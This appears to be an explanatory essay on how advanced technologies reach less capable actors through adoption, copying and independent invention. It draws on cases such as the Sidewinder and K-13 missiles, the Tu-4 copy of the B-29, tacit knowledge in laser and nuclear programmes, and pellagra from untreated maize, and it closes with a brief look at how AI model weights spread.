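# How advanced technology spreads to less capable actors: adoption, copying and independent invention

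## In what three ways can a technology reach a less capable actor?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the people who first made it work to other people, firms and states, many of which could not have produced it. A country with no aircraft industry may fly jet fighters, and a small company may run software that took a large one years to write. An actor that lacks the inventor's skill, money or industry can get a technology in three ways. In adoption, it uses a technology that it cannot make. In copying, it makes a working version from a specimen, plans or outputs without understanding why the design works. In independent invention, it reaches a working design through its own research, without the original or its plans.

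We can tell these routes apart by asking whether the recipient can use the technology, whether it can make another one, and whether it can explain the design well enough to change it. A recipient can explain the design, in this sense, if its engineers know what each part does and can predict what will happen if they alter it.

| Route | Can it use the thing? | Can it make another? | Can it explain the design well enough to change it? |
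|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Yes | No | No |
| Copying | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent invention | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third test is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because a copy and an original invention both work when they leave the factory. Better evidence tends to come some years later, when the makers try to improve their first version.

The three routes are a way of sorting cases, not an established theory. Economists more often divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion, a scheme that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter in the 1930s. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) illustrates these stages with nuclear power. The invention was Enrico Fermi's wartime reactor in Chicago, which showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible. Innovation came sixteen years later, in 1958, when a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity.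 Diffusion followed, with more than a hundred American reactors. Schumpeter's stages follow one technology through time, while the three routes describe how one recipient came to have it. Under the three routes, a party that later reaches the same result through its own research also counts as an inventor.

Whether an actor is "less capable" depends on the task. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but a year later its engineers still had a good deal to learn from the Sidewinder, a small American missile. The actor may be a state, a firm or a small group, and it may lack money, skill, materials or industry. Small groups are not always less capable. *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* (Young, 2021) recounts how a team at a US Navy test station in China Lake, California, developed the Sidewinder on a small budget with mostly existing parts, while two of the Navy's own bureaus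 tried to end the project.

### The heat-seeking missile of the 1950s

A heat-seeking air-to-air missile uses an infrared sensor in its nose to detect a jet's hot exhaust and steer towards it. The Sidewinder first flew successfully against a target in September 1953 and was deployed on US Navy carriers in July 1956. Within a few years Taiwan, the Soviet Union and Britain had each got a heat-seeking missile in a different way.

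Taiwan adopted the Sidewinder in the summer of 1958, when its air force was fighting that of the People's Republic of China over the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese MiG-17s could fly higher and faster than Taiwan's American-made F-86 Sabres, which often failed to get within gun range. In August the United States rushed Sidewinders to the island and modified the Sabres to carry them. Taiwan was the first foreign country to receive the missile, according to The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*, which dates the missile's first success in combat to 24 September (Young gives 22 September). According to a Chinese-language account cited by The War Zone, Taiwanese pilots fired six missiles that day and brought down four aircraft. Taiwan could use the Sidewinder but had no means of building one, and its pilots did not need to know how the seeker worked.

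Actors that pass the first test can still differ in how well they use a technology, and even the inventor's own air force could use it poorly. Western reports credited Taiwan's pilots with hits from about 60 percent of their missiles over the whole crisis, a figure that The War Zone considers high. American crews who fired the same weapon over North Vietnam in the 1960s hit with about 10 to 15 percent. Young attributes the difference partly to luck and surprise in 1958, when the enemy knew nothing of the missile and the fights took place at high altitude against a cold sky, and partly to American crews firing from positions where the missile could not follow its target.

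The Soviet Union copied the Sidewinder missile. On 28 September 1958, a Sidewinder hit a Chinese MiG-17 and lodged in it without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. The Soviets learned that China had at least one of the missiles and, after some persuasion, obtained it. Their engineers took it apart and measured it to work out how to make their own, a process called reverse engineering. Their copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960. Western forces later captured some K-13s, and examiners found that they could swap parts between a K-13 and a Sidewinder and either missile would still work.

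Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the Sidewinder, holds instead that the Soviets got the plans from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for them, and copied the design so closely that they repeated the part numbers. Wennerström did leak information about the missile, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the captured missile from China. The difference matters little here, because using stolen plans and using a captured missile are both copying.

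The table's "no" on the third test fits the first K-13s of 1960 but describes the later ones poorly. The version that went into mass production in 1962 had a seeker that needed about 22 seconds to settle, a very long time for such a weapon, which may mean that the engineers had reproduced the parts before they had mastered the principle. But Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of the team that built the missile, compared the Sidewinder to "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". By 1967 the same team had put into service a K-13 that homed on radar reflections instead of heat, a change that required a fair understanding of the missile.

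Britain invented its own heat-seeking missile. In 1951 the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation research body, judged that infrared seekers had become good enough for a weapon, and the Ministry of Supply issued a specification that year, two years before the Sidewinder's first successful firing. De Havilland Propellers developed the missile and launched one from an aircraft in 1954, and it entered service in 1957 as the Firestreak. It did the same job as the Sidewinder, but its layout was so different that a team copying a Sidewinder would hardly have arrived at it. The Firestreak weighed almost twice as much. Its sensor worked at −180 °C, and its valve electronics ran so hot that the launching aircraft had to pump ammonia through the missile to cool them. The electronics filled most of the front, so the designers wrapped the warhead around the rocket nozzle at the back.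 That left no room there for the machinery that moved the tail fins, so they put it in the nose and connected it to the fins with long rods.

The designers met the third test with the Firestreak's successor, the Red Top of 1964. They replaced the valves with transistors, so the electronics no longer needed cooling and the guidance section became much smaller. The warhead could then move forward to the middle of the missile and the fin machinery back to the tail, leaving room for a stronger motor. The usual top speed rose from about Mach 2.4 to Mach 3.2. The designers could rearrange the missile this way because they understood why each part had been where it was.

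An independent inventor may know that somebody else has succeeded, and that knowledge alone can prompt the work, an effect known as stimulus diffusion. Independent invention does not guarantee a better product. Britain had invented the Firestreak missile, but by the 1982 Falklands War it had adopted the Firestreak's American rival, the Sidewinder. Its Sea Harrier jets carried a later version, the AIM-9L, and the task force took delivery of 200 of these shortly before leaving Ascension Island. Young reports that more than 80 percent of those fired hit their targets. The labels therefore apply to particular cases rather than to countries, and an actor that could invent a technology may still prefer to buy it.

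### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Both hardware and knowledge pass from one party to another on these routes, and the knowledge can be explicit or tacit. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) uses the definitions of the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is information that "can be formulated in words or symbols", such as drawings, formulas and computer code. People can store, copy and send it without ever meeting. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People gain it by practice or by learning from somebody who already has it, usually in person.

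Nuclear programmes have drawn on both explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge spread when Soviet spies took blueprints and specifications from the American bomb project during the Second World War, and when Iraqi scientists later worked from the specifications in a 1960 report by Gernot Zippe on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Carrigan uses Iran to illustrate tacit knowledge. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, but many of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and they solved the problem with fabric gloves. At 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, the trace of sweat and skin left by a hand is enough to wreck the machine.

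The story comes from a television interview that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation gave in 2006, so it is the programme's own account of its troubles. The rule about gloves is an example of tacit knowledge that could be put into words but "has not been". It takes one line to write, but nobody had told the Iranians, who found it by trial and error. Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of centrifuges and "probably weeks of working time". Lacking this sort of knowledge delays a recipient, but lacking a skill that nobody can put into words, such as an experienced machinist's feel for a cut, might cause a much longer delay.

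Both forms matter to users as well as makers. Grubler points out that people need know-how to use an artifact as well as to produce it, as when someone has to learn to drive a car. Pilots armed with the Sidewinder had to learn where to fire it from, and by some accounts the Taiwanese practiced against American fighters standing in for MiGs. So even adoption, which requires the least of the recipient, involves learning to use the technology as well as acquiring it.

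### Where the division blurs

Licensed production does not fit neatly into any one row of the table. The inventor sells the right to make the technology, normally with the drawings and often with tools and advice. By 1965, according to Young, many members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) had adopted the Sidewinder and started their own production lines. Like a copyist, a licensee can make more units, but it has permission. How well it understands the technology will vary from firm to firm. De Havilland Propellers itself began in 1935 as the licensed maker of an American company's propellers.

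Historians sometimes disagree about whether a technology was adopted or copied. China produced a version of the K-13, the PL-2, and completed tests of it in 1967. The War Zone calls the PL-2 licence-built, while other accounts call it a reverse-engineered copy of the K-13, which was itself a copy. The Soviet Union had handed over the technology in 1962 as part of a sale of fighter aircraft, which makes the licence account plausible, but a factory that receives drawings may still have to take a specimen apart to learn what they omit.

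Training by the inventor is even harder to classify. Carrigan argues that almost every state with a successful nuclear programme sent some of its first scientists abroad to train and then brought them home, and that these states rarely recruited foreigners for important work. In her most detailed case, South Africa in the 1950s already had scientists who understood the theory of nuclear energy but did not know how to build or run a programme, a combination the table omits. It sent people to laboratories in Europe and America, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Most of this training concerned peaceful uses. People who return from such training can explain and change what they build, as an independent inventor can, but they neither discovered everything themselves nor copied a single design.

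Many products mix bought parts, copied parts and parts the maker designed itself. The radar-guided K-13 joined a copied airframe to a new guidance section. Air forces also mix equipment from different sources. Around 1970, Israeli squadrons flew French-built Mirages with Israeli-made missiles and, for a time, with K-13s that Israel had seized from Egypt in 1967. In such cases, it makes more sense to apply the three tests to each component than to the finished weapon.

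### Why the question now arises for AI

Governments and researchers have begun to ask how powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will spread. Transferring an AI model differs from transferring a missile because a trained model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers that a computer has adjusted step by step while processing large amounts of text or other data. The computation used in this process is called training compute. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that is small by present standards, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, but its 175 billion weights take up around 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own machines and offer API (application programming interface) access, in which a customer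 sends requests over the internet and receives the model's answers. A small firm can therefore use a very capable model without having any of the industry that produced it. Studies of how language models spread already distinguish several mechanisms, from downloading a model to training a replica. A person who has downloaded the weights can copy them in minutes but may be unable to train a similar model, so the test of whether the recipient can "make another" needs to be restated for AI.

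## How can someone make a thing they do not understand?

A working example already reflects its designer's decisions, so a copyist who reproduces it accurately benefits from those decisions without having to work out the reasons for them. The copyist still has to find out what each part is made of and how to make it.

### Reverse engineering step by step

Reverse engineering usually goes through seven steps, though a large team will work on several at once.

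1. The copyists obtain a specimen, and preferably more than one, so that they can take one apart, keep another whole for reference and operate a third.
2. They dismantle it in the reverse of the order in which the maker assembled it, and record where each part was.
3. They measure and weigh every part and identify its material, which may require chemical analysis.
4. They make drawings that a factory can work from.
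5. They find a supplier for each part, or create one if no firm within reach makes anything like it.
6. They build the copy.
7. They test it against the original and look for the cause wherever the two behave differently.

Measuring a part to copy it is hard because one specimen gives only one value for each dimension, while a designer's drawing also gives a tolerance, the range within which the part will still work. The copyist cannot tell whether a hole is slightly wide because it has to be or because the drill was worn that day. A second specimen helps, but with only one, the safest course is to treat every measurement as if it mattered.

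Some products also give few clues to how they were made. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) discuss a person who finds a discarded tool beside scraps of food and infers from its shape what it was for and how to make another. They consider this plausible for simple tools, but less so as the construction becomes harder to infer from the object. For example, someone can measure the dimensions of a steel part, but the heating and cooling that hardened it leave only indirect traces.

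### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The best-known case of reverse engineering is the Tupolev Tu-4, a Soviet copy of the Boeing B-29 Superfortress. The B-29 was the heaviest bomber yet built, with pressurised crew compartments and remotely aimed guns. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the United States ignored a Soviet request for 120 of them. On 29 July 1944, a B-29 damaged in a raid on Manchuria made a forced landing at Vladivostok. Three more soon came down on Soviet territory, one of which crashed. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft.

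In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29 and put it into production within two years. Tupolev's own strategic bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. His engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground for reference, continued to fly a third and took spare parts from a fourth, which had crashed. They measured, photographed and weighed every piece of the dismantled plane, down to the fasteners, and wrote a description of each.

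Accounts differ on whether 105,000 was the number of parts or the number of drawings. *A compelling story from aviation history* (Bayou Renaissance Man, 2014) reports 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings, made by a thousand draftsmen. *Soviet Tupolev Tu 4 bomber* (Mike's Research, 2023) reports 105,000 drawings, so one of the two is probably mistaken. The second source also reports that 900 factories and research institutes were involved.

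The B-29's dimensions were in inches, and Soviet industry used the metric system. Much of the bomber's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, which is 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills did not roll sheet in that thickness and could not convert to American sizes. Mike's Research reports that the engineers used sheets of between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres instead. A 1.8-millimetre sheet is about 13 percent heavier than the American one, and over a whole bomber that would have cost a good deal of range or bomb load, while a thinner sheet might have been too weak. The engineers therefore had to work out how much strength each aluminium part needed before they could decide whether to go up or down. They kept the weight of the finished aircraft within one percent of the target. (Whether they also converted the other dimensions is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes metric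 conversion on every drawing, while Bayou Renaissance Man has Tupolev deciding early on against it to save time.)

Several of the materials were new to Soviet industry. Chemists had to work out the composition of alloys, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants, and factories then had to change their methods to produce them. The electronics were even harder to copy. A set of General Electric analog computers aimed and fired the B-29's guns, using switches and other small components that no Soviet factory had made. At the first production plant, in Kazan, thousands of workers learned new skills while working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

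The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, 23 months after Stalin's order. Three Tu-4s appeared at a Moscow air show that August. Western observers hoped at first that these were the three captured B-29s, but a fourth aircraft, a passenger version called the Tu-70, ruled that out. Soviet factories eventually built about 850 Tu-4s, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*.

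### What the copyists had to understand

Tupolev's engineers and their suppliers had to understand materials and production thoroughly, because they could not fake an alloy or a vacuum-tight seal. But they did not need Boeing's reasoning. Boeing had specified smooth skin joints and flush rivets because they reduced drag. A copy with the same joints and rivets has the same low drag, even if its builders have never calculated it. Boeing used remote-controlled guns because a pressurised cabin cannot have large openings for gunners. The Soviet team had to build the aiming computers, which was difficult, but they did not have to discover that the bomber needed them.

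Stalin wanted an exact copy. Tupolev obeyed partly out of fear. He had been in prison a few years earlier on absurd charges of selling an aircraft design to the Germans, and he knew that the secret police might treat any change as treason. When suppliers lobbied for their own products, he insisted on the Boeing sample. Exact copying also made engineering sense. Changing one part may force changes in its neighbours, and somebody who does not know why a part is the way it is cannot predict which ones. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* draws a similar lesson from a tournament between strategies for copying and refining. After many rounds of refinement, a product becomes so good that an individual can rarely devise a variant to match it, and blind copying can become the better choice.

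Where the Soviet engineers copying the American B-29 bomber could not copy it exactly, they needed to know more. To choose a different thickness of aluminium, they had to know what load the part carried. They were able to replace the plane's Wright engines with a Soviet engine, the Shvetsov ASh-73TK, partly because Soviet factories had been building Wright engines under licence for years. They also replaced the .50-calibre machine guns with 23-millimetre cannon. How much design knowledge a copyist needs therefore depends largely on how much the local materials and parts force the copy to differ from the original.

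Tupolev's bureau knew much more about aircraft than pure copying required. The Tu-70, the passenger version of the bomber, flew in November 1946, six months before the bomber itself, and measuring a bomber would not have been enough to design a passenger aircraft.

### Can people improve a design without understanding it?

Tupolev started from a finished design. Researchers who study human evolution disagree about whether people can also gradually improve a design that none of them understands. Supporters of the cultural niche hypothesis think they can, by copying the best version around and keeping the changes that happen to work. Supporters of the rival cognitive niche hypothesis think people innovate, and pass innovations on, because they understand cause and effect.

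In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on the question. They built a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and let it roll down a sloping track one metre long. Each weight could go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Two properties decide how fast the wheel rolls. It turns more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it starts better if its centre of mass is initially high and towards the front. These partly conflict, because moving a weight outwards to raise the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to turn.

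The participants were French university students in chains of five. Each student had five tries at arranging the weights and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, against a possible maximum of about 154. This cut the time to cover the metre from roughly 29 seconds to 25. The average test score hardly changed, from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. Random guessing would have given 3.3.

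In another 14 chains, each student could also write a short theory of the wheel for the next student. These wheels improved at about the same rate. Only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both properties. Those who received a theory about one property understood that property better and the other worse, probably because the theory led them to try a narrower range of wheels.

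A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak noticed a possible flaw in the test. Each question offered three answers, wheel 1, wheel 2 or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. The team explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that students who expected all three answers to come up equally often would have lost about a third of their marks by choosing it. The team rebuilt the wheel and wrote a longer test without that option. This time understanding rose from one student to the next, and so did the wheel's speed.

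Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the original test, with the "no difference" answer removed, rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a participant's wheel. But the researchers also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. These grades rose over the first four positions in the chain, and higher grades went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

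All three experiments found that wheels improve down a chain, and the second and third suggest that understanding improves too. But neither shows that the wheels improved because people understood them better, since people may simply learn more from handling better wheels. The students in the first experiment also tended to put the centre of mass in sensible places from the start, which narrowed their search. The wheel made improvement easier as well, because every try produced an accurate score within half a minute. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* notes that copying the most successful version works more slowly when results are noisy or take a long time to appear, as they do with most real technologies.

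A field study of the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who use bows in everyday life, found that skilled bow makers understood some of the ways a bow's design affects its performance but not others. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster or slower if the bow were harder to pull, or if the string sat further from the wood, and compared the answers with what engineers know about bows. Older men did no better than younger ones, and some features of the bows seemed to follow custom more than performance.

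This result partly supports both sides. The Hadza make excellent bows without fully understanding how a bow works, as the cultural niche hypothesis predicts, but they do understand part of it, and Harris himself thinks the two hypotheses are compatible. The result also doesn't give the wheel experiment fully independent support, because the anthropologist Robert Boyd was an author of both studies. Most people who copy a technology probably understand some of how it works and don't need to understand all of it.

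### How much cheaper is it to imitate?

If an imitator can skip much of the original reasoning, imitation should cost less than innovation. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner first tried to measure the difference in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), using figures for 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take. The costs covered the stages from applied research to building the plant and starting to market the product.

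On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Mansfield later pointed out in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the cost ratio varied widely. For about half of the products it was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation had, often because making related products had given the innovating firm know-how that its patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily get.

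Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11 percent, and competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The effect was largest in drugs, at about 30 percent, because without a patent a rival can find out a drug's composition fairly cheaply and start making it. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation easier, since the firm would have had to publish information it was keeping secret.

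These figures may not apply directly to a less capable actor. Mansfield's imitators were mostly established firms in the same industry that already had laboratories, suppliers and trained staff. An actor without these would have to pay for them as well. The study also counted only legal imitation, including the cost of inventing around patents, so some of the imitators were doing their own design work. Someone with stolen drawings might spend less.

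The complexity of the product also matters. The economist Scherer (2015) notes that an imitator of a new airliner may have to spend as much money and time as the first firm. The Tu-4 seems closer to that airliner than to Mansfield's average product. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the cost of the B-29 programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, and reports that the Soviet Union also spent more on its version than on any earlier aviation project. Copying the B-29 spared the Soviets the risk of choosing a design that failed, but they still had to build up much of the industry needed to make it.

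### Maize without the lime

A copyist who does not know the reasons for a design can leave out something important because it appears to do nothing, as happened when maize spread from the Americas. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long boiled and soaked dried maize in water with lime (calcium hydroxide) or wood ash before grinding it. This visibly loosens the hulls and produces a dough that holds together. The lime also releases niacin, a B vitamin, but cooks could not see this effect. In untreated maize, most of the niacin is in a form that the human body can barely absorb.

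Maize reached Europe after Columbus's voyages, but the lime treatment generally did not come with it. Europeans could grind the dry grain in their own mills and cook it as porridge, so they had no obvious reason to think anything was missing. People with a varied diet came to little harm without the treatment, but poor people who ate almost nothing but maize developed pellagra, a disease that causes rough, inflamed skin, diarrhoea, dementia and eventually death. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described it in Asturias in 1735. It later became widespread in northern Italy and, in the early twentieth century, in the American South. The beans and other foods that earlier maize eaters commonly ate with their maize also helped protect them, but the lime treatment made it much safer to rely heavily on maize.

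Trial and error did not quickly correct the mistake. The connection was hard to see because pellagra takes months to appear and spared maize eaters whose diets were a little better. Those who did see it often drew the wrong conclusion. Some physicians blamed spoiled grain, and others suspected an infection. From 1914 Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service gathered evidence that a poor diet was the cause, and in 1937 researchers identified niacin as the missing substance.

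The Mexican cooks did not know about niacin either. Their practice worked because each generation repeated all of it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about manioc, a root that some peoples process in several steps without knowing what each step is for. Someone who copies a method without knowing the reasons for it can keep succeeding while the situation stays the same, but when the materials or surroundings change, they cannot tell which steps still matter.

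People also tend not to pass on reasons unless they have needed them. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* describes an experiment in which participants in a fishing game left messages for later players. When conditions stayed constant, most messages simply recommended a bait. When conditions varied from one participant to the next, more of the messages explained which fish to aim for, and later players could adapt that advice. Even then, many participants recommended a bait that would soon be out of date, since conditions had never changed during their own turn. A cook in a village where everybody used lime would likewise have had no reason to wonder what happened to people who went without it.

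Once scientists knew why soaking maize in lime protected people, the practice was no longer necessary. Beginning around 1940, American millers and bakers added niacin to flour and bread, which protected people who had never heard of soaking maize in lime.

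## Why is a full set of plans often not enough?

A full set of plans is often not enough because plans hold only explicit knowledge, and the people who drew them up may have left out a step without realising that it mattered. Plans should still make copying easier, since they give the materials and tolerances that someone with only a specimen has to guess. Tupolev's engineers had no such help when they copied the B-29, because they worked from captured aircraft without Boeing's drawings.

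### Harry Collins and the TEA laser

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure, but electricity tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of exciting all of it evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. It first ran such a laser early in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970.

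Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, chose the TEA laser partly because so few laboratories were building it that he could interview people at every one. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was standard in any laser laboratory. Someone who had built one before could assemble the simplest version in a few days. When a laboratory failed, a lack of money or effort was therefore unlikely to be the reason. It was also easy to tell who had succeeded, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He traced how knowledge of the laser spread from Quebec through American laboratories to British ones.

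The journals contained good information on how to build the laser, but Collins reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that every scientist who managed to copy it had also learned something crucial through personal contact. Nobody succeeded by learning from a middleman who had not built one himself. Even when the teacher had built a working laser, learners usually needed a long period of contact, and some never got theirs to work.

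The unsuccessful builders did not know, for example, that the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. The laser draws its pulse of electricity from this large capacitor, and a long wire has too much inductance, which slows sudden changes in current. A circuit diagram does not show how long a wire should be, so people who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the electrode. People who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. They could copy the frame without knowing anything about inductance.

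Collins can now explain the wire in a few sentences, so this knowledge was tacit only in the sense that nobody had written it down. That may be why middlemen were no help, since they could pass on only what they had noticed or heard.

The study has limits. Collins observed laboratories that had found their own contacts, and the better-connected ones may also have been more skilled or more determined. He also studied the laser in its first few years, when knowledge of it was scarcest. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, so a laboratory that only wanted to use one could buy it.

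*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes the early spread of the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles to smash atoms. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it in the 1930s, but builders elsewhere often failed unless they had one of his students to help. When Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

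*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) examines a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, which Western scientists took twenty years to repeat. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. Unlike the laser builders, who knew when they had failed, a laboratory that cannot repeat a measurement may not know whether it lacks a skill or the first laboratory made a mistake. In the second case, trying harder is pointless. Collins found an extreme version of this problem among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors in the early 1970s, who could not agree on whether a working detector should detect anything.

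### Copying the first atomic bomb

A few people can build a TEA laser at a bench. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether tacit knowledge also mattered in programmes with the resources of a state. If it did, even a country that had the documents would have had to repeat much of the original work.

The inventors of the atomic bomb themselves underestimated the practical work. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

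The Soviet Union had unusually good documents on the American atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of a bomb. The United States tested this design in July at Trinity, New Mexico, and used it against Nagasaki in August. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, was already developing a bomb of his own, but he and his colleagues decided that a copy would be safer. They tested the copy in 1949, four years after receiving the description, while the Americans had taken about three years to develop the original.

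When Khariton first asked for 70 people to staff his design centre, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. By his account, the scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and Fuchs's information did not greatly reduce the experimental work, though Khariton had some reason to play down the spies' contribution to his own achievement. The largest difficulties seem to have been in engineering, because his scientists had little experience of production. In 1948 General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, became Khariton's deputy and took charge of engineering. The documents helped the Soviet team to choose a direction. Together with a history of the project that the American government published in 1945, they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

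Britain had experienced people as well as documents when it began its own atomic bomb programme in 1947. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, but they had to leave their written records there, and an American law ended the collaboration in 1946. The returned scientists compiled a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle, but they knew much less about how to make some of the parts, because no member of the mission had worked on everything. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, including over 1,000 working on the weapon itself, and it carried out its first test that October.

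The British bomb also ended up with a different design. The team thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon and wanted to finish the assembly in flight. This created a new safety problem, and in September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, decided to alter the design. The team changed it again in 1951. These changes are weak evidence of a lack of skill, since they followed from a different view of safety. But they made the rest of the work harder, because the British had to work out the consequences themselves, as Soviet engineers did when they changed the thickness of the B-29's skin.

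The United States founded the Livermore laboratory in California in September 1952 as its second nuclear weapons laboratory. Staff with the right clearance could read whatever the first, Los Alamos, had written. But few of them had designed a nuclear weapon before, and poor relations between the laboratories made it difficult to work face to face. Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first bomb was so weak that it left its supporting tower standing. A third test, of a hydrogen bomb in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore had no success until March 1955.

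### How much of the delay came from missing skill?

All the later national programmes took longer than the American one, according to the dates in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the 1995 article. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a second, much larger stage, so countries develop it after the atomic bomb.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years |
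|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 1967 | 3 |

We cannot use these figures to work out how long missing skill delayed the first bomb, because each of these countries also had to produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. In the American project, this was a much larger job than designing the bomb. The workforce building the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State peaked at 45,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they cannot say how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The programmes also differed in urgency and funding. The British programme, for example, had to compete with other parts of government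 for skilled staff.

The Soviet Union worked on design and production at the same time, so a design problem delayed the first test only if solving it took longer than producing the fissile material. It had to build an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, which probably explains more of the four years it took than any gap in Fuchs's description. But production also required tacit knowledge. The Iranian engineers who had to learn about gloves, for example, were trying to produce material. We therefore cannot fully separate the time spent on fissile material from the time lost for lack of skill.

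Livermore comes closer to a fair test because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material, so a shortage cannot explain why it took two and a half years to achieve a success. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two bombs used a novel material, and an experienced team might also have failed with them. Pakistan would be a better test if press reports are right that China gave it both a proven design and enough uranium for two bombs, since Pakistan still took several years to master the design.

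The first tests of the overseas programmes also count against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because all of them worked, as far as outsiders know. But a country that had spent years producing enough material for one bomb had good reason to check everything before using it, while Livermore could risk a failure. Missing skill may therefore have added months of preparation to the overseas programmes, a delay that is much harder to see than a failed test.

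But the Soviet Union, Britain and China each took less time than the United States to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Only France took longer. By then each country had an experienced team and knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Designers also told MacKenzie and Spinardi that explicit knowledge is more useful in this second stage. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for a country's first nuclear weapon.

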